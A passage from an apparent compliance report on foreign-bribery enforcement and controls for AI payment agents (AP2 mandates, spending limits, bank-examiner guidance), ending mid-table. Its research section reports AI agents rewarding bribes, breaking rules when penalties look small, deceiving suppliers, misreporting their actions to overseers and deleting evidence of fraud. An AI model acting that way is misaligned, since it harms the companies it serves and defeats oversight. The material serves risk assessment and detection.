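### Scoular's bribes to customs officials

The Scoular case closely resembles the example. According to the Department of Justice's *Agricultural Company to Pay Over $10M to Resolve Foreign Bribery Case*, Scoular used customs brokers to bribe Mexican officials between 2013 and 2019 so that trains carrying corn and other products could cross the border even after inspectors found dirt and other impurities. The brokers paid about $2,000 per train and billed Scoular for "reinspection fees". The bribes totaled more than $400,000 and saved the company more than $6.5 million.

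Scoular's employees knew about the bribes and discussed them on WhatsApp. A payment agent with a $50,000 limit would have paid all of these invoices. Checking whether the reinspections had happened might have caught them, and so might searching for trains that failed inspection and then crossed after a standard fee.

Scoular did not report itself, so it fell into Part III. It signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement and paid a penalty of $9,769,521, which was 25 percent below the bottom of its fine range. The bottom of the range was therefore about $13 million, or twice what Scoular saved, so prosecutors apparently started from the statutory maximum, as in the equipment maker's table. With the same discount, the equipment maker would pay $9 million.

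But Scoular forfeited only $414,351, roughly the amount of the bribes, rather than the $6.5 million it had saved. If it had reported in time, it might have had to give up all those savings to get a declination. Reporting might therefore have reduced the roughly $10 million it paid by less than $4 million. Scoular would also have avoided a criminal charge and three years of reports to prosecutors.

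Prosecutors did not require Scoular to have a monitor, and the compliance terms closely follow the Department's standard language, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Crossing Borders*. Some of the bribe money had reached people who helped operate a cartel, and prosecutors took this into account when deciding how to resolve the case, even though Scoular did not know about it. A company that assumes its bribes are too ordinary to interest prosecutors could be wrong for the same reason.

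### Whether the rewards make up for weaker enforcement

Companies may have lost much of their reason to invest in controls during this period. Mondaq's *Anticorruption Enforcement and the FCPA* reports that the FCPA Unit had only about a dozen prosecutors and that the SEC appeared to have dissolved its own specialist unit. Three more prosecutors announced their departure in June 2026, though the Department advertised for replacements that month, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026*. Anti-Corruption Report's *2025 in Review*, which draws on interviews with defense lawyers, reports that many companies are adjusting their compliance programs to the new conditions.

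The other reading is that a predictable reward strengthens the case for controls, because a company can't report a bribe it hasn't found. Governance Intelligence's *DOJ unveils nationwide policy to boost corporate self-reporting* (2026) predicts that the policy will put more pressure on boards to detect, investigate and report misconduct quickly.

Balt's case supports this second reading. The company paid about $602,000 in bribes to a senior doctor at a French public hospital, according to Willkie's *DOJ declines to prosecute medical device company Balt for FCPA violations* (2026). That is more than Scoular paid. But according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Resolves Foreign Bribery Investigation with Balt SAS*, Balt reported itself while its internal investigation was still under way, received a declination, and gave up about $1.2 million. Prosecutors charged two individuals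 instead of the company.

The comparison isn't perfect, because Scoular gained far more from its bribes and some of its money reached people tied to a cartel. Still, the outcomes differ in the way the policy promises. The policy also applies outside foreign bribery. In June 2026 the German technology company Bosch avoided prosecution over exports to Huawei by cooperating and paying $36 million, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*.

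These cases are better evidence that prosecutors keep their promises than that the promises persuade companies to report. Balt's declination letter is dated March 17, 2026, one week after the policy came out, so Balt must have decided to report under earlier rules. The Department announced five corporate declinations in 2025, more than in other recent years, according to Paul, Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*. But Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* warns that the companies that received declinations that year almost certainly reported during the previous administration.

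How well a reward for reporting works also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose the equipment maker discovers the bribes. If it reports them, it gives up $6 million. If it keeps quiet, prosecutors find out anyway, and it then cooperates, it gives up the $6 million and pays a $9 million penalty, for a total of $15 million. On these numbers alone, keeping quiet costs less on average if the chance of getting caught is below 40 percent. If prosecutors took only the amount of the bribes, roughly as they did with Scoular, the break-even point would be about 63 percent.

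Legal fees, the damage from a criminal charge and the risk to individual managers would change the calculation, probably in favor of reporting. But when prosecutors bring only a few foreign-bribery cases against companies each year, many managers will think their chance of getting caught is well below 40 percent. A larger discount can't fully make up for a low chance of discovery, so the first reading better describes the incentives that US foreign-bribery enforcement creates now.

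Leniency for other reasons further weakens the incentive to self-report, because a company that might escape punishment anyway has less to gain from reporting. In May 2026, prosecutors asked a judge to dismiss bribery-related charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani, arguing that India could handle the matter better. Companies whose agreements ended early also got relief that the self-reporting policy had not promised them. Anderson, Meshulam and Ullal, in *Making Sense of the Pause, Reset and Emergent Risk in FCPA Enforcement*, describe enforcement as active but less predictable.

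But companies don't fully control whether they get caught. Whistleblowers can earn awards, and middlemen can cooperate with prosecutors. One of Scoular's customs brokers pleaded guilty nine months before the company settled. Other countries also enforce their own laws. Balt resolved a parallel case in France, and in May 2026 the British company Ultra Electronics agreed to pay £10 million in fines for failing to prevent bribery.

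These cases also take years. Scoular settled in 2026 over bribes that ended in 2019. If a payment agent starts paying a corrupt broker today, the company may have to explain its controls to a later administration's prosecutors, who could have different priorities and offer a different discount.

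## 2025 and 2026: AI agents gain authority to pay, and the controls built around them

A company that wants credit from prosecutors for controlling a payment agent needs evidence of what it allowed the agent to spend. In 2025 and 2026, technology and payment companies began building that evidence into payments. Their main tool is the mandate, a digitally signed permission that limits what an AI agent may buy or pay.

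### What payment agents can do

AI agents in a purchasing department can choose a supplier, place an order, match the invoice to the order and send the money. A company can automate all of these steps or keep people in charge of some. In April 2026, Mastercard completed agent-led business transactions in Australia and New Zealand, according to DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*. Dakota's payment software lets customers cap how much an agent spends, or how many payments it makes, over a set period.

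It is unclear how many companies let AI pay their suppliers. The businesses behind these systems have mostly announced standards, products and first transactions, which show what agents can do but not how much money they handle. Prosecutors therefore have little common practice against which to judge whether a company's controls on its agent were reasonable.

Shoppers can give agents similar authority over smaller sums. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for AP2, a standard Google developed, gives the example of an agent that buys a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. In November 2026, Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

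### One payment under Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In April 2026 it released a new version that supports payments when nobody is present to approve them (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Google also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, a nonprofit industry group that develops standards for proving identity online.

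AP2 is designed for online checkouts, so the equipment maker's customs broker would have to send a digital checkout in place of an ordinary invoice. If it did, a payment with nobody present would follow these steps:

1. The payment agent drafts two "open" mandates. One limits what the agent may buy and from whom, and the other limits what it may pay.
2. An accounts manager approves both on a "trusted surface", a screen that no AI model controls. The trusted surface signs them with the manager's digital key and ties them to the agent's own key, so that no other agent can use them.
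3. Later, when the manager is no longer present, the agent requests customs services. The broker sends back a signed checkout that lists the services and the $40,000 price.
4. The agent fills in two "closed" mandates for this exact purchase and signs them with its own key.
5. A credential provider, the business that supplies the company's card or account details, checks the payment against the manager's limits. If the payment passes, the provider issues a payment token. The card network may check the limits too.
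6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the broker, which checks that the purchase fits the manager's limits and starts the payment.
7. The broker's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and processes the payment. The broker and the processor each return a signed receipt.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in ordinary code, even if the business running them uses AI for other work. If a supplier tricks an agent into overpaying, the agent still can't exceed the manager's limit, because no AI model decides whether the limit applies.

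AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available limits. The manager could name the broker as the only payee, cap each payment at $50,000, allow one payment a month for a year and cap the total at $500,000. The broker's twelve invoices, which total $480,000, would all fall within these limits if sent monthly.

A company should test these limits before relying on them. The AP2 documentation defines the cap on each payment in cents, but its example is "100.50", which looks like dollars. Software that misread the units could make a $50,000 limit a hundred times too high or too low.

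The credential provider and the card network can check the payee, the amount, the date and the payment method. The payment mandate has no field for the payment's purpose, only a code, calculated from the broker's checkout, that links the two documents. The company's bank may also receive a signal that an AI agent took part.

The seller is responsible for comparing the purchase with the manager's instructions. This is sensible when the main danger is an agent ordering the wrong shoes, since an honest shop wants to avoid a dispute. But if the seller is corrupt, it doesn't help. The broker can sign a checkout for $40,000 of "customs services", and the later checks will confirm only that nobody has altered that description.

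### The records that remain

After a successful payment, the agent stores the open mandate, the closed mandate and the receipt. Together they show what the manager allowed, what the agent bought and that the payment went through. In UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related standard for online checkouts, the buyer's signature also covers the seller's signature, so neither side can easily change the terms afterward.

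Several businesses may hold copies of the payment mandate, including the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor. The checkout mandate, which shows what the company bought, may be available only from the agent and the seller. If the equipment maker deleted its agent's records, the only signed description of the broker's services might be in the broker's files.

AP2 leaves it to others to decide how long records are kept. Its standard records also have no place for the agent's reasons for choosing a supplier, any warnings it produced or staff's answers to its questions. These records are the most likely to show whether an employee knew about a bribe, so the company has to keep them separately.

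### Cards, OpenAI and Stripe, and stablecoins

The card networks are working on similar systems. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent, a standard that works with AP2. On April 28, 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would draw on both to write specifications for agent payments. According to its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, a working group will evaluate both and develop them further. A company that adopts AP2 0.2 now should therefore expect changes.

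EMVCo, which maintains technical specifications for payment cards, has its own draft framework that would let merchants, card issuers and networks see what a consumer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). That information would be more useful to a bank than an amount and a payee, although the draft concerns consumers more than companies that pay invoices.

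OpenAI and Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol on September 29, 2025. It connects an AI assistant directly to a merchant's checkout, and payments go through Stripe with a shared payment token, according to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*. AP2 adds a layer of signed permissions that can work with cards and other payment methods, and it does not depend on one payment company.

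Agents can also pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. One of Google's AP2 samples uses x402, a protocol for such payments. In October 2026 the identity company Proof and Circle, which issues a major stablecoin, said they would demonstrate how open identity and payment protocols can work together, according to PYMNTS's *Circle and Proof Help Businesses Trust AI Agent Transactions* (2026).

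An important difference between these methods is whether a company can get its money back. A cardholder can often dispute a charge, whereas a stablecoin transfer is usually final. Recovering the money could help a company that had paid a fraudulent supplier, but it would not undo a bribe.

No single protocol is likely to win, according to PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026). Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were working in September 2026 to make their protocols compatible, as McConvey (2026) reported in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*. Until they succeed, a company that uses several systems will have to add up its agent's spending itself. A $200,000 budget in one system won't reflect what the agent has already paid the same broker through another.

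### What a signed mandate proves

A signed mandate is good evidence that management authorized a payment, which is what the accounting-control rules address. It shows the limits that applied on the day of the payment and makes later changes easy to detect. It is much better evidence than a manager's memory of how someone set up the software.

But the signature may not be a manager's. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to establish trust. The person can approve the mandate with a digital credential from an outside issuer, such as a card company, or the business that supplies the agent can obtain the person's consent and sign with its own key. If the equipment maker used the second method, the signature would show only that its software supplier vouched for the consent, so the company would need its own record of which employee gave it.

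The employee also needs authority to consent. AP2 defines the user as the human who initiates the task and provides financial authority. That definition fits a shopper spending their own money, but an employee spends the company's. If the junior buyer could approve mandates, a payment might pass every outside verification even though company rules required a director's approval. The company therefore has to control who can sign mandates, just as it controls who can sign checks.

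A properly authorized mandate doesn't show that the payment was lawful. The equipment maker's twelve payments could all have valid signatures, an approved payee and amounts within the limit even if the broker passed some of the money to an official.

AP2 allows new kinds of limits, so the equipment maker could require each payment to match a shipment that the broker had cleared. However, anyone checking the mandate must reject a limit they don't know how to evaluate, and a credential provider is unlikely to have the company's shipping records. It makes more sense for the company to match payments to shipments itself before its agent signs anything.

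Signatures could also help prosecutors. If the buyer learned about the bribes after the sixth invoice and then personally approved the seventh, the signed approval would give prosecutors the evidence they need of the act and its date. In describing AP2, PayPal likewise ties accountability to the user, the merchant or the card issuer, not the agent.

### The twelve invoices under different controls

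The equipment maker's original control was a $50,000 limit on each invoice. The table compares it with other controls that the company could have used:

| Control | Possible setting | Effect on the twelve $40,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each payment | $50,000 | All twelve go through. |
| Total budget | $200,000 a year for each broker | Five go through, and the sixth stops. |
| Approved-payee list | Only brokers that compliance staff have checked | None go through if the check reveals the broker's ties to an official. Otherwise, all twelve do. |
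| Separate agents for choosing and paying | The paying agent needs proof of the work from another source | The invoices stop if the work is missing. They go through if the broker did real work but overcharged for it. |
| Human approval | All payments over $25,000 | All twelve reach a person, who may approve them. |
| Logs | Staff can search payments by payee | None stop automatically, but a reviewer could notice the pattern after two or three. |

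The total budget limits the damage without requiring anyone to recognize a bribe. Under AP2, though, only payments made under the same open mandate count toward the budget. If the manager signed a new mandate each quarter with a $200,000 budget, the broker could collect $120,000 every quarter and never reach the limit.

A broker could also use several companies. If each payee has a separate $200,000 budget, three companies could collect up to $600,000. To guard against this, Dakota's software requires customers to set an overall cap on spending or on the number of payments before they add a payee. But the cap must be high enough for all the honest brokers that share it, and the higher it is, the more a corrupt broker can collect before reaching it.

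An approved-payee list is only as reliable as the checks made on each payee. AP2 identifies a merchant by an ID, a name and, optionally, a website, none of which shows who owns the business. Changes to the list also need protection, because the list adds little if the payment agent can add a payee on its own or the buyer can do so without a second person's approval.

Companies have long barred the employee who chooses a supplier from also paying it. AP2's standard roles do not enforce this separation for AI agents. Its shopping agent finds the product, builds the checkout and makes the purchase. Version 0.2 also does not cover passing a mandate from one agent to another. The equipment maker would have to build the separation itself, for example by letting one agent recommend brokers while a second pays only brokers that compliance staff have approved.

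This arrangement would protect the paying agent from a supplier's sales pitch or hidden offer, a danger researchers have studied in experiments. But if both agents use the same AI model and read the same supplier file, the second may well repeat the first one's mistake. The paying agent should therefore have different evidence, such as customs records that did not come from the broker.

Splitting invoices is a familiar way to avoid a rule that requires human approval for payments above a set amount. If the broker learned that the company reviewed only payments above $25,000, it could send twenty invoices for $24,000 each and collect $480,000 without review. A threshold based on the total paid to one broker is harder to avoid. If a person had to review the account once payments passed $100,000 in a year, the original third invoice would trigger the review.

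Reviewing every payment would be expensive. The equipment maker's agent makes 60,000 payments a year, or about 240 each working day, so at two minutes each, reviewing them would take one person eight hours a day. If only 240 of those payments go to customs brokers abroad, a person could review them all at about one a day. The company could arrange this under AP2 by leaving foreign brokers out of the agent's open mandates, so that a person would have to directly approve each purchase from them.

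This targeted review is probably the best protection in the table, because only it could stop the first invoice even if the broker had passed its background check and done some real work. But a reviewer who sees only a $40,000 invoice and a valid signature will probably approve it, so reviewers also need evidence of the work and of market rates.

### The Comptroller's framework for bank examiners

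Bank regulators have also considered how much authority to give an AI agent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. On November 4, 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business, including payments. The framework does not apply to the equipment maker, but its way of classifying risk is useful for any company with a payment agent.

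The OCC suggests classifying AI by the possible consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given the software, and how closely people oversee it. It treats technical sophistication as less important, noting that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

The AI questions in the Justice Department's 2024 Evaluation might therefore not cover a rules-based program that pays foreign brokers, even though that program could be among a company's riskiest software. A company that reserved its strongest controls for its most advanced AI could leave that program almost unsupervised.

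The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank could consider whether it can reverse a decision, how much money is at stake, how independently the software acts and what permissions it has, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The equipment maker's agent would probably rank high by these measures, because it can send $50,000 abroad without anyone's approval and the company cannot undo a bribe.

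The company could reduce the risk without changing the AI model. If the agent only prepared payments to foreign brokers and a person released them, the agent would have less authority and closer supervision. If the agent were later allowed to release those payments itself, the company would need to reclassify it, even though the software had not changed.

The OCC distinguishes between two kinds of human supervision. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves an action before it happens. With a "human on the loop", a person actively monitors the software and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A manager who only receives a weekly summary of payments already sent would not count as a "human on the loop", because the manager could not stop any of them.

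Examiners may also check whether a bank monitors both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This matters for bribery because a few corrupt payments hardly change an average. Examiners may also consider outside AI agents that interact with the bank. In response, a bank may start asking business customers what their payment agents are allowed to do, so the framework could affect the equipment maker indirectly.

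The framework sets no binding requirements. The OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, and examiners are not supposed to treat AI as a separate category of risk, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC also words the framework cautiously, writing that a bank's controls "could" become stronger as the potential consequences increase.

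Banks may still treat the framework as a set of expectations. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that the Government Accountability Office found earlier guidance on financial models to be a rule in practice. It also criticizes regulators for exempting generative and agentic AI from newer model guidance without providing a replacement. The OCC's framework fills part of that gap by giving examiners topics to ask about, but it doesn't specify how good banks' answers must be.

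Prosecutors could not charge a bank with violating the framework. But if examiners had asked a bank who could stop its payment agent, and the bank had no answer and changed nothing, it would later struggle to convince prosecutors that nobody had recognized the risk.

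## 2025 and 2026: tests of AI agents that offer or take inducements, and of ways to detect them

A signed mandate limits what a payment agent can spend, but it doesn't show how the agent will behave if a supplier offers it something for approving an invoice. Researchers began to measure this kind of behavior in 2025 and 2026, mostly in games and simulated companies. Newer models have since replaced many of the ones they tested.

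### A bribery game for AI agents

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, November 2026) adapts a game that Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues designed in 2017 to study corruption. Five AI agents play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a shared pool. Each point in the pool gives every agent 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points, depending on the version of the game, so contributing leaves an agent worse off but the group better off. One agent is the leader throughout and can fine the others, which gives them a reason to contribute.

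The agents can also send each other points with a private note attached. In the original game, a leader who accepted a member's payment could not also punish that member. In this version, the leader decides separately whether to take the points and whether to impose a fine, so any leniency is the leader's choice.

Baltaji and Varshney ran 4,320 games. In each game, all the AI players used the same model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. They instructed every agent to maximize its own final score. They told some leaders to maximize the group's earnings as well, and others to put the group first if the two goals conflicted.

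GPT-5.6 Luna agents often paid the leader, and paying worked. The table shows the average fine, in points, for agents that contributed nothing to the pool, in games where payments were private:

| Leader's instructions | Agent offered nothing | Agent offered a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize own score | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Maximize own score and group's earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Put the group first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

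Even leaders told to put the group first fined payers about 70 percent less. Agents that paid and escaped a fine again contributed nothing and made another offer in at least 75 percent of cases. When leaders refused the points, agents put 1.2 to 2.9 more points into the pool in the next round.

Claude Haiku 5.5 agents rarely offered the leader anything, and leaders tended to impose larger fines on the few that did. But leaders in these groups often fined members so much that it reduced the gains from cooperation. When leaders pursued only their own score, allowing private payments cut the group's earnings by 11.5 percent, although hardly any agents made an offer.

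In half of the games, all the agents could see past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and fines, but the payments continued. With this disclosure, offers to the leader tripled or quadrupled in GPT-5.6 Luna groups. Those groups' earnings fell by 7.3 percent under leaders who looked after only their own score, and did not clearly change under other leaders. In Claude Haiku 5.5 groups whose leaders put the group first, disclosure raised earnings by 9.1 percent.

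The results were worse when the researchers replaced one member with a simple program that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point per round. Disclosure then reduced earnings by 4.5 to 15.2 percent in five of the six combinations of model and instructions. The other agents could see that one player did not contribute, and in GPT-5.6 Luna groups they could also see that paying the leader helped a player avoid fines.

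This is a weak argument against keeping logs of what a payment agent does, because the agents that saw the record could not punish or replace the leader, whereas a compliance officer who reads the logs can shut the payment agent off. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Baltaji and Varshney report that disclosure did help in another game, where AI leaders had to win elections. Those leaders made private deals, but disclosure held them to their promises.

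The game also differs from a purchasing department in ways that limit what can be concluded from it. Few companies would instruct a payment agent to maximize its own score. The agents chose whether to pay, so the lower fines may partly reflect other differences between payers and non-payers. The scripted free rider never changed its offer, and every AI player in a game used the same model.

A real payment agent could still have something to gain. If the equipment maker rated its agent partly on suppliers' feedback, the customs broker could reward the agent with praise for approving invoices. The safest response is to remove that reward, because the instruction to put the group first did not stop the leniency.

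### People who leave the cheating to a machine

The people who set up a payment agent may also behave differently because it is a machine. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to roll a die ten times and report the results. For each roll, participants earned the number they reported in cents, so they could earn more by lying.

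About 95 percent of the people who reported their own die rolls were honest. Among those who delegated the reports to software, about 75 percent were honest when they had to write the rule for each roll, and about half were when they chose examples for the software to learn from. Only about 15 percent were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them get a dishonest result without asking for one.

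This finding does not depend on how good any particular AI model is, so it should stay relevant longer than the tests of models. A manager who tells a payment agent only to clear shipments quickly and cheaply acts much like the participants who turned the dial toward profit. But the participants were playing for cents, and a manager who sets a vague goal may not have thought about bribery at all, in which case the manager would not be willfully blind.

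The researchers also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other people. Machine and human agents differed more in how often they complied. GPT-4 complied with 93 percent of the fully dishonest requests and human agents with 42 percent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In a similar game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 61 and 26 percent.

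Newer models have replaced all those tested here (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so the compliance rates may not apply to current ones. The comparison of safeguards can still guide a company's first tests of its own. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. By analogy, the equipment maker should test a specific rule, such as a ban on paying brokers for undocumented services, rather than rely on a general instruction to act ethically.

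### Purchasing agents that weigh the fine

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested behavior closer to the equipment maker's situation. Twelve AI models acted as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down and get goods delivered on time. The instructions included a state regulation on purchases above $1,000, which in its strictest wording required suppliers to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for printer toner, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

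Across all the experiments, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent. When the rule was a plain requirement and the instructions mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models followed it every time. When the models were also told that an audit was unlikely and that the fine would be $2,400, exactly the difference in price, compliance fell from 100 percent to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 48 percent for Gemma 4 31B, while five models stayed at 100 percent.

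Some models therefore seem willing to break a rule when they judge that the gain outweighs the known penalty. A company that gave its payment agent a summary of how rarely prosecutors bring foreign-bribery cases could make bribery more likely, even if a lawyer wrote the summary as a warning. Pressure from managers and other employees also led to many violations.

In 96 percent of more than 6,000 violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it was breaking. Two of the models that most often failed to mention the rule when breaking it, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Flash, were among the four most compliant. A company that searches its agent's logs for mentions of its anti-bribery policy could find many violations and still miss those where the agent doesn't mention the policy. The experiment tested an environmental rule that is easy to check, so the share of violations with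 no mention of the rule could be quite different for bribes.

The wording of an offer can also affect whether an agent accepts it. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), twelve models could use a tool to collude unfairly with another player. Some accepted it while acknowledging that it was unfair, and a model that refused a tool labeled "unfair" might accept the same tool without the label. A company's tests should therefore use the words a corrupt broker would use, such as "expediting fee" or "partner rebate", because an agent that rejects every invoice marked "bribe" may still pay one with a more innocent label.

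The structure around an agent may matter as much as the model. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, had AI agents play government institutions under three forms of government. GPT-5-mini agents abused their authority or exchanged favors in 75 percent of runs under one form and 30 percent under another. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate ranged from zero to 60 percent. Both models did best under the form with the most distributed oversight, which is consistent with the usual advice to have one agent choose a supplier and another pay it. The study relied on a separate AI model to judge what counted as corruption, though that model substantially agreed with people on a sample of 200 passages. Both tested models have since been superseded.

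### Simulated businesses and dishonest suppliers

An agent can also lose money to suppliers that cheat it. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 AI models run online stores for a simulated year, starting with 100,000 yuan. The models could buy from 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent. Some of the fraudulent suppliers inflated their prices, falsely claimed urgency or charged membership fees. Others took the money and sent too few goods or defective ones.

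Every model bought something from fraudulent suppliers, and the highest earner was one of the worst at avoiding them. The table shows averages over five runs for a few of the models:

| Model | Final assets (yuan) | Share of spending that went to fraudulent suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431,000 | 18.48% |
| Fable 5 | 805,000 | 3.46% |
| GLM 5.2, high setting | 301,000 | 1.99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259,000 | 0.12% |
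| GLM 5.2, maximum setting | 115,000 | 19.68% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1,100 | 20.11% |

A company that chose its purchasing agent by profit alone would have picked GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.8 sent 5.41 percent of its spending to fraudulent suppliers, far more than Opus 4.7. The difference between the two settings of GLM 5.2 suggests that even a change in configuration calls for a new test. But results varied so much between runs that small differences in rank mean little. The researchers are mainly from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, though Qwen did not rank first at avoiding fraud.

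The models contacted fraudulent suppliers at similar rates, but the share of contacts that led to an order ranged from 4.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 31.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Membership-fee scams succeeded only three times in the whole evaluation, while defective goods accounted for more than half of the money that went to fraudulent suppliers. Fraud that looked like an ordinary purchase was therefore much harder for the models to avoid than fraud that involved an odd request. A bribe in a customs broker's invoice also looks like an ordinary purchase, but the broker may deliver everything it promised, so there would be no bad delivery to expose the bribe.

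In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported that all three models deceived suppliers while running simulated vending machine businesses, though they did not collude with each other. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, recognized that price-fixing might break antitrust law but later moved toward similar arrangements anyway.

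These were not bribes, and the suppliers were simulated. But an agent that invents a competing quote to get a discount may leave a false document in the company's purchasing files. For a US-listed company, that could become an accounting problem even if the agent was trying to save money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has since moved such tests into real businesses, but its scores are based on profit, which would not reveal whether an agent had offered or taken an inducement.

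### Hidden commissions

A commission can influence an AI system's advice even if no one offers the system anything during the conversation. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) studied travel-booking assistants, which earn different commissions from different hotels and airlines. Liu compared a sales message written by an AI model that knew about the commissions with a plain factual description of the same trip. A second AI model, playing the traveler, read both.

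With one model as the traveler, the sales message increased acceptance by 7.69 percentage points, or a net 11 of 143 cases. With another, the increase was 3.5 points, which was too small to be sure of in that sample, though a larger sample supported it. Liu picked cases in which the traveler's decision was close to changing, so the average effect on all bookings would probably be smaller. The test also used small, older models and no real travelers.

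Liu summarizes two experiments in which Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 people choose e-books. The researchers had randomly marked one-fifth of the titles as sponsored. Participants chose a sponsored book 61.2 percent of the time with an AI assistant and 22.4 percent with ordinary search. Most did not notice the steering.

The equipment maker would face this risk if it bought its payment agent from a software supplier that earned commissions from customs brokers. The agent could favor those brokers in its recommendations without any message or payment that the equipment maker could see. The equipment maker should therefore ask the supplier who else pays it, and require an answer in the contract.

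### How a prosecutor could use these experiments

None of these results can prove what happened at a particular company. The rates vary so much by model and instructions that a prosecutor could not apply the 70 percent reduction in fines from one game to the equipment maker's agent. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, which is why Okamoto and colleagues placed their test in a realistic workplace chat. If no person at the company had a corrupt intention, an experiment cannot substitute for one.

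The experiments are more useful for judging what the company should have foreseen. An equipment maker that started using a payment agent in 2024 could plausibly say that it knew of no tests in which such agents broke purchasing rules, but a company that starts in 2027 will find that harder to say. Prosecutors could also point out that the tests were fairly simple and ask why the company had not tried something similar on its own agent.

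A company can use the same research in its defense if it ran similar tests on several models, chose one that did well and kept the results.

### Four ways to look for inducements

Tests before launch won't catch everything, so a company also needs to look for payments, offers or terms that resemble bribes or kickbacks. It can use four methods, each of which relies on different evidence.

The simplest detection method is a set of rules, such as flagging several invoices just below an approval limit or a payee whose bank account is in an unrelated country. Rules are cheap and easy to explain to a prosecutor. A rule that flagged commissions just below the approval threshold would have caught SAP's two payments at 14.9 percent. But a broker or employee who learns the rules can avoid them.

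Anomaly scoring measures how far a payment is from normal. Suppose other brokers charge the equipment maker an average of $10,000 per shipment, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the fees vary) of $4,000. A $40,000 invoice is then 7.5 standard deviations above the average and should get a very high score. If the software compared the broker only with its own past invoices, the third identical invoice would look normal. The method also works poorly when bribery is routine. Scoular's brokers repeatedly charged about $2,000 per train, so the fee was normal for Scoular.

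Link analysis looks for connections between payees and officials, such as a shared address, phone number, bank account or company director. It might find that the customs broker is the official's brother-in-law. It works only if someone has recorded the connection, and it would miss a friendship or a company that the official owns through someone else.

A language model can read invoices, contracts, shipping records and staff messages together. It could detect that a broker billed for an inspection on a day when no shipment arrived, or flag the Albemarle vice president's email about an unusually high commission. Older software would need a separate rule for each. But the model can read only what the company has kept, and in SAP's case an employee deleted the most revealing words from an email before forwarding it.

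An agent's messages can also be wrong. *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026), whose subtitle calls speech "a weak proxy for action", describes a simulated trading firm in which AI traders report their positions to an AI manager who can't see what they actually hold. A company that has a language model read its payment agent's explanations could be misled in the same way, so it should compare the explanations with bank and customs records that the agent did not write. It should also prevent the agent from altering its own logs, since *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that AI agents covered up fraud in simulations.

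### Why most alerts are false

When bribes are rare, even a detector that flags most corrupt payments (high recall) can produce mostly false alarms (low precision).

Suppose a large company makes 1,000,000 payments a year, of which 100 are corrupt. Its detector has 90 percent recall and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest payments:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt payments | 90 | 10 | 100 |
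| Honest payments | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
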